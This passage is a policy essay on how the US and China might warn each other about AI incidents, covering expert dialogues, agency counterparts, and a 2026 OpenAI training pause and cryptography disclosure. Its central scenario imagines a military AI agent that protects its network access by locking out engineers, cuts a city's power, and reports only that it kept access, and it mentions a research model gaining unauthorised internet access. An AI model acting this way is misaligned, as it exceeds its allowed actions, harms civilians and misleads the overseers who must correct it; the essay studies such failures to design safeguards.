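Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of the Track 2 dialogue laid the groundwork for the 2024 statement on nuclear launch. Sullivan credits more than a year of official negotiation. Both could be right, since experts can make an idea familiar before officials need it, but Brookings is describing the influence of its own project. Edelman, who takes part in the dialogue, was more modest in the conversation with Hass, saying that such talks can never claim more access than official ones and can only hope to contribute better ideas. Hass added that many meetings seem to achieve nothing and then progress comes in steps.

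Track 2 contacts had a clearer effect in the autumn of 2020, when their warning about Chinese fears helped prompt General Milley's call.

Experts can also produce reference material for officials. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams wrote parallel American and Chinese glossaries, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has since gained ten terms. This work is slow, but it could keep two duty officers from arguing over what "autonomous" means. Some experts later take government jobs, as Horowitz and Scharre point out. Others meet officials directly in Track 1.5 talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports one in Beijing in August 2026, where representatives of Chinese government agencies were due to discuss AI with Americans.

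Congress offers another route. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called in November for a permanent dialogue with China. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

None of these routes could carry a warning about a secret military failure, because the experts would not know about it.

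### An AI agent in a power grid

Suppose an American military unit uses an AI agent to map Chinese networks in peacetime. The agent may explore the networks but must not disrupt them. It detects that engineers at an electricity company are about to close the route it uses to get in. It learned during training to protect its access above almost everything else, so it locks the engineers out. Its commands trip several substations, and a city of two million people loses power at 2.10 a.m.

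The unit must notice the misalignment before it can raise it with a rival. The agent may report only that it kept its access, and the officers on duty may learn about the blackout from the news. They may also lack the expertise to tell a misaligned agent from an ordinary software fault. The armed forces can fix much of this weakness by keeping cleared engineers from the model's developer on call, much as air forces rely on manufacturers after a crash. The early-warning method that Kelly and colleagues took to China could also help if the unit had decided beforehand which signs should make it stop an agent.

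Investigators then have to work out who or what caused the blackout. Intelligence officers spend their careers looking for enemies, so they may first suspect that a foreign service hijacked the agent. Their counterparts in Beijing will suspect the Pentagon. Both suspicions are reasonable, and investigators should check for a hijacker, but it would be dangerous to leave the agent running while they look. They could switch it off before they know the answer, and tell China that they are investigating.

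The next step is getting permission to tell China, and this is where the case for using security officials is strongest. A Treasury official might not be cleared to know that the unit existed and could not order it to stop, whereas a senior defence official could know about it and stop it. But the defence official also has the strongest reasons for silence, because a confession would reveal that the United States had infiltrated a Chinese electricity company. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections, which Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also cite, applies to a single message of this kind.

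The secret matters less after the blackout, though, because Chinese engineers are now searching their network and will probably find the intrusion. American officials could give the time of the event, say that nobody had ordered it and confirm that the unit had stopped, without explaining how the agent got in. The remaining drawbacks are mostly embarrassment and responsibility for the damage. The president would probably have to weigh these personally, which could take hours.

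Sending the message should be the easiest step. Military command centres have staff, translators and secure lines available overnight, and their officers practise for emergencies. A finance ministry has less reason to keep such staff on duty. But the duty officer would have to choose between the defence telephone link and the agreed AI incident channel, which neither government has said is open. It would help if the two governments rehearsed such a case together. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar simulation of AI crises, which the Institute for Security and Technology ran in Washington in April 2025.

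China may then not reply, as happened after the balloon incident in 2023. The message should therefore ask only for an acknowledgement, and the Americans should switch the agent off without waiting for one. Jiang's concern about automatic responses matters more here, because a message that reached the leadership at breakfast would be too late if a Chinese defensive system had begun striking back at 2.11.

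Finally, Chinese officials have to decide whether "our AI did it" is a cover story. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the blackout was an accident. Suppose also that a government would send this message after 80 per cent of accidents, and as a lie after 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. Of 200 such blackouts, 60 would be accidents, followed by 48 true messages, and 140 would be attacks, followed by 56 false ones. The message would therefore raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident only from 30 to 46 per cent.

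Evidence is much more convincing when a liar would not want to give it. The Americans could hand over the agent's records and close their other routes into Chinese power companies. If a government would do this after half of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, there would be 30 honest cases and 7 false ones, and the chance that the incident was an accident would rise to 81 per cent. However, secrecy rules make this most convincing kind of evidence the hardest to release.

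One precedent for a claimed accident is the Indian missile that landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan in March 2022, which India called a mistake. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, note that the missile caused no casualties but led to fears that Pakistan would respond in kind. A blackout in a large city would probably kill people, for example by cutting power to medical equipment, and Chinese leaders would be under more pressure to retaliate.

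Even a well-run procedure could easily fail at one of its six steps. If each step worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, the figure would fall to 26 per cent. Agreeing on a message format beforehand would make several steps more reliable, because officials would have less to decide at the time.

The steps change if the agent belongs to a company. There may be no secret military access to protect, so releasing the evidence would be easier. But a general cannot order the company to switch off its model. Security officials are therefore much better placed to handle failures of military AI than of commercial AI. The armed forces also use commercial models, so they would often need the company's engineers to handle military failures too.

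### Who would speak for each government

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the AI dialogue | Treasury | Vice premier for economic policy |
| Handle AI in arms control | National Security Council, State Department, Pentagon and others | Foreign ministry's arms control department |
| Make or take a military crisis call | Pentagon | Defence ministry and PLA, once the leadership agrees |
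| Stop a military AI agent | Military chain of command | Military chain of command, under the Central Military Commission |

The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) contrasts the scattered American arrangement with China's. The American arrangement would be a nuisance for Beijing, because a Chinese official who wanted to discuss AI and nuclear warning systems would have to guess which agency spoke for Washington.

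China's advantage is smaller than it looks. A foreign ministry department other than arms control led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, and an economic official leads now. Soviet diplomats negotiated about missiles whose names they did not know, and Chinese diplomats may know just as little about the PLA's AI agents. If a Chinese AI agent caused a blackout in Texas, the arms control department might be the last part of the Chinese government to find out.

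The American problem should be easier to solve, because the president could name one person. A May 2026 column in Townhall proposed that each government designate a counterpart with the power to set up ways of coordinating. The United States could sensibly choose a National Security Council staff member with clearance for military programmes and a direct line to the Pentagon's command centre. This person would also need engineers who could explain why a model had disobeyed. China would need someone who could reach the Central Military Commission quickly, and Xi would probably have to approve that arrangement himself.

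### Two disclosures in late 2026

The closest thing to a published threshold for alerts is Bessent's proposal for a mechanism covering AI incidents that could affect national security, reported in Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Two cases from the following weeks show that this wording leaves unclear which incidents would qualify.

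OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began on the same weekend that Bessent and He discussed the incident channel in New York. If the access was as limited as OpenAI says, the model probably put nobody in China at risk, and an urgent alert to Beijing would have been excessive. An alert would also have revealed that a leading American laboratory had stopped work on its best models.

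But a company that stops such work for eleven days evidently thinks something serious has happened. The other side would also most want to learn from near misses like this one. The routine exchange that Godek and Elmgren propose would be better for discussing these than an emergency line. OpenAI could wait until it had fixed its safeguards to explain how they had failed, when the information would be less useful to an attacker.

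The second case came on 5 December. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that the US government briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

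These findings clearly affect American national security, and probably China's too, since much of the world uses the same cryptography. But nobody has mentioned warning China in advance. Telling China which algorithms were weak would help it protect its own networks, but could also help it break into American ones. American intelligence agencies might also want to use the weaknesses themselves. The US government did tell a trusted ally, but its security officials would be the first to object to telling a rival in a case like this.

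A narrower definition of an incident would make the channel more usable. It could require both that an AI system did something its operators had not allowed and that the result could seriously harm the other country. OpenAI's research model seems to have done something its operators had not allowed, but it probably did not endanger China. The cryptographic weaknesses could endanger China, but as far as anyone has said, the models that found them were doing what researchers had asked. Neither case would require an alert, but the blackout would.
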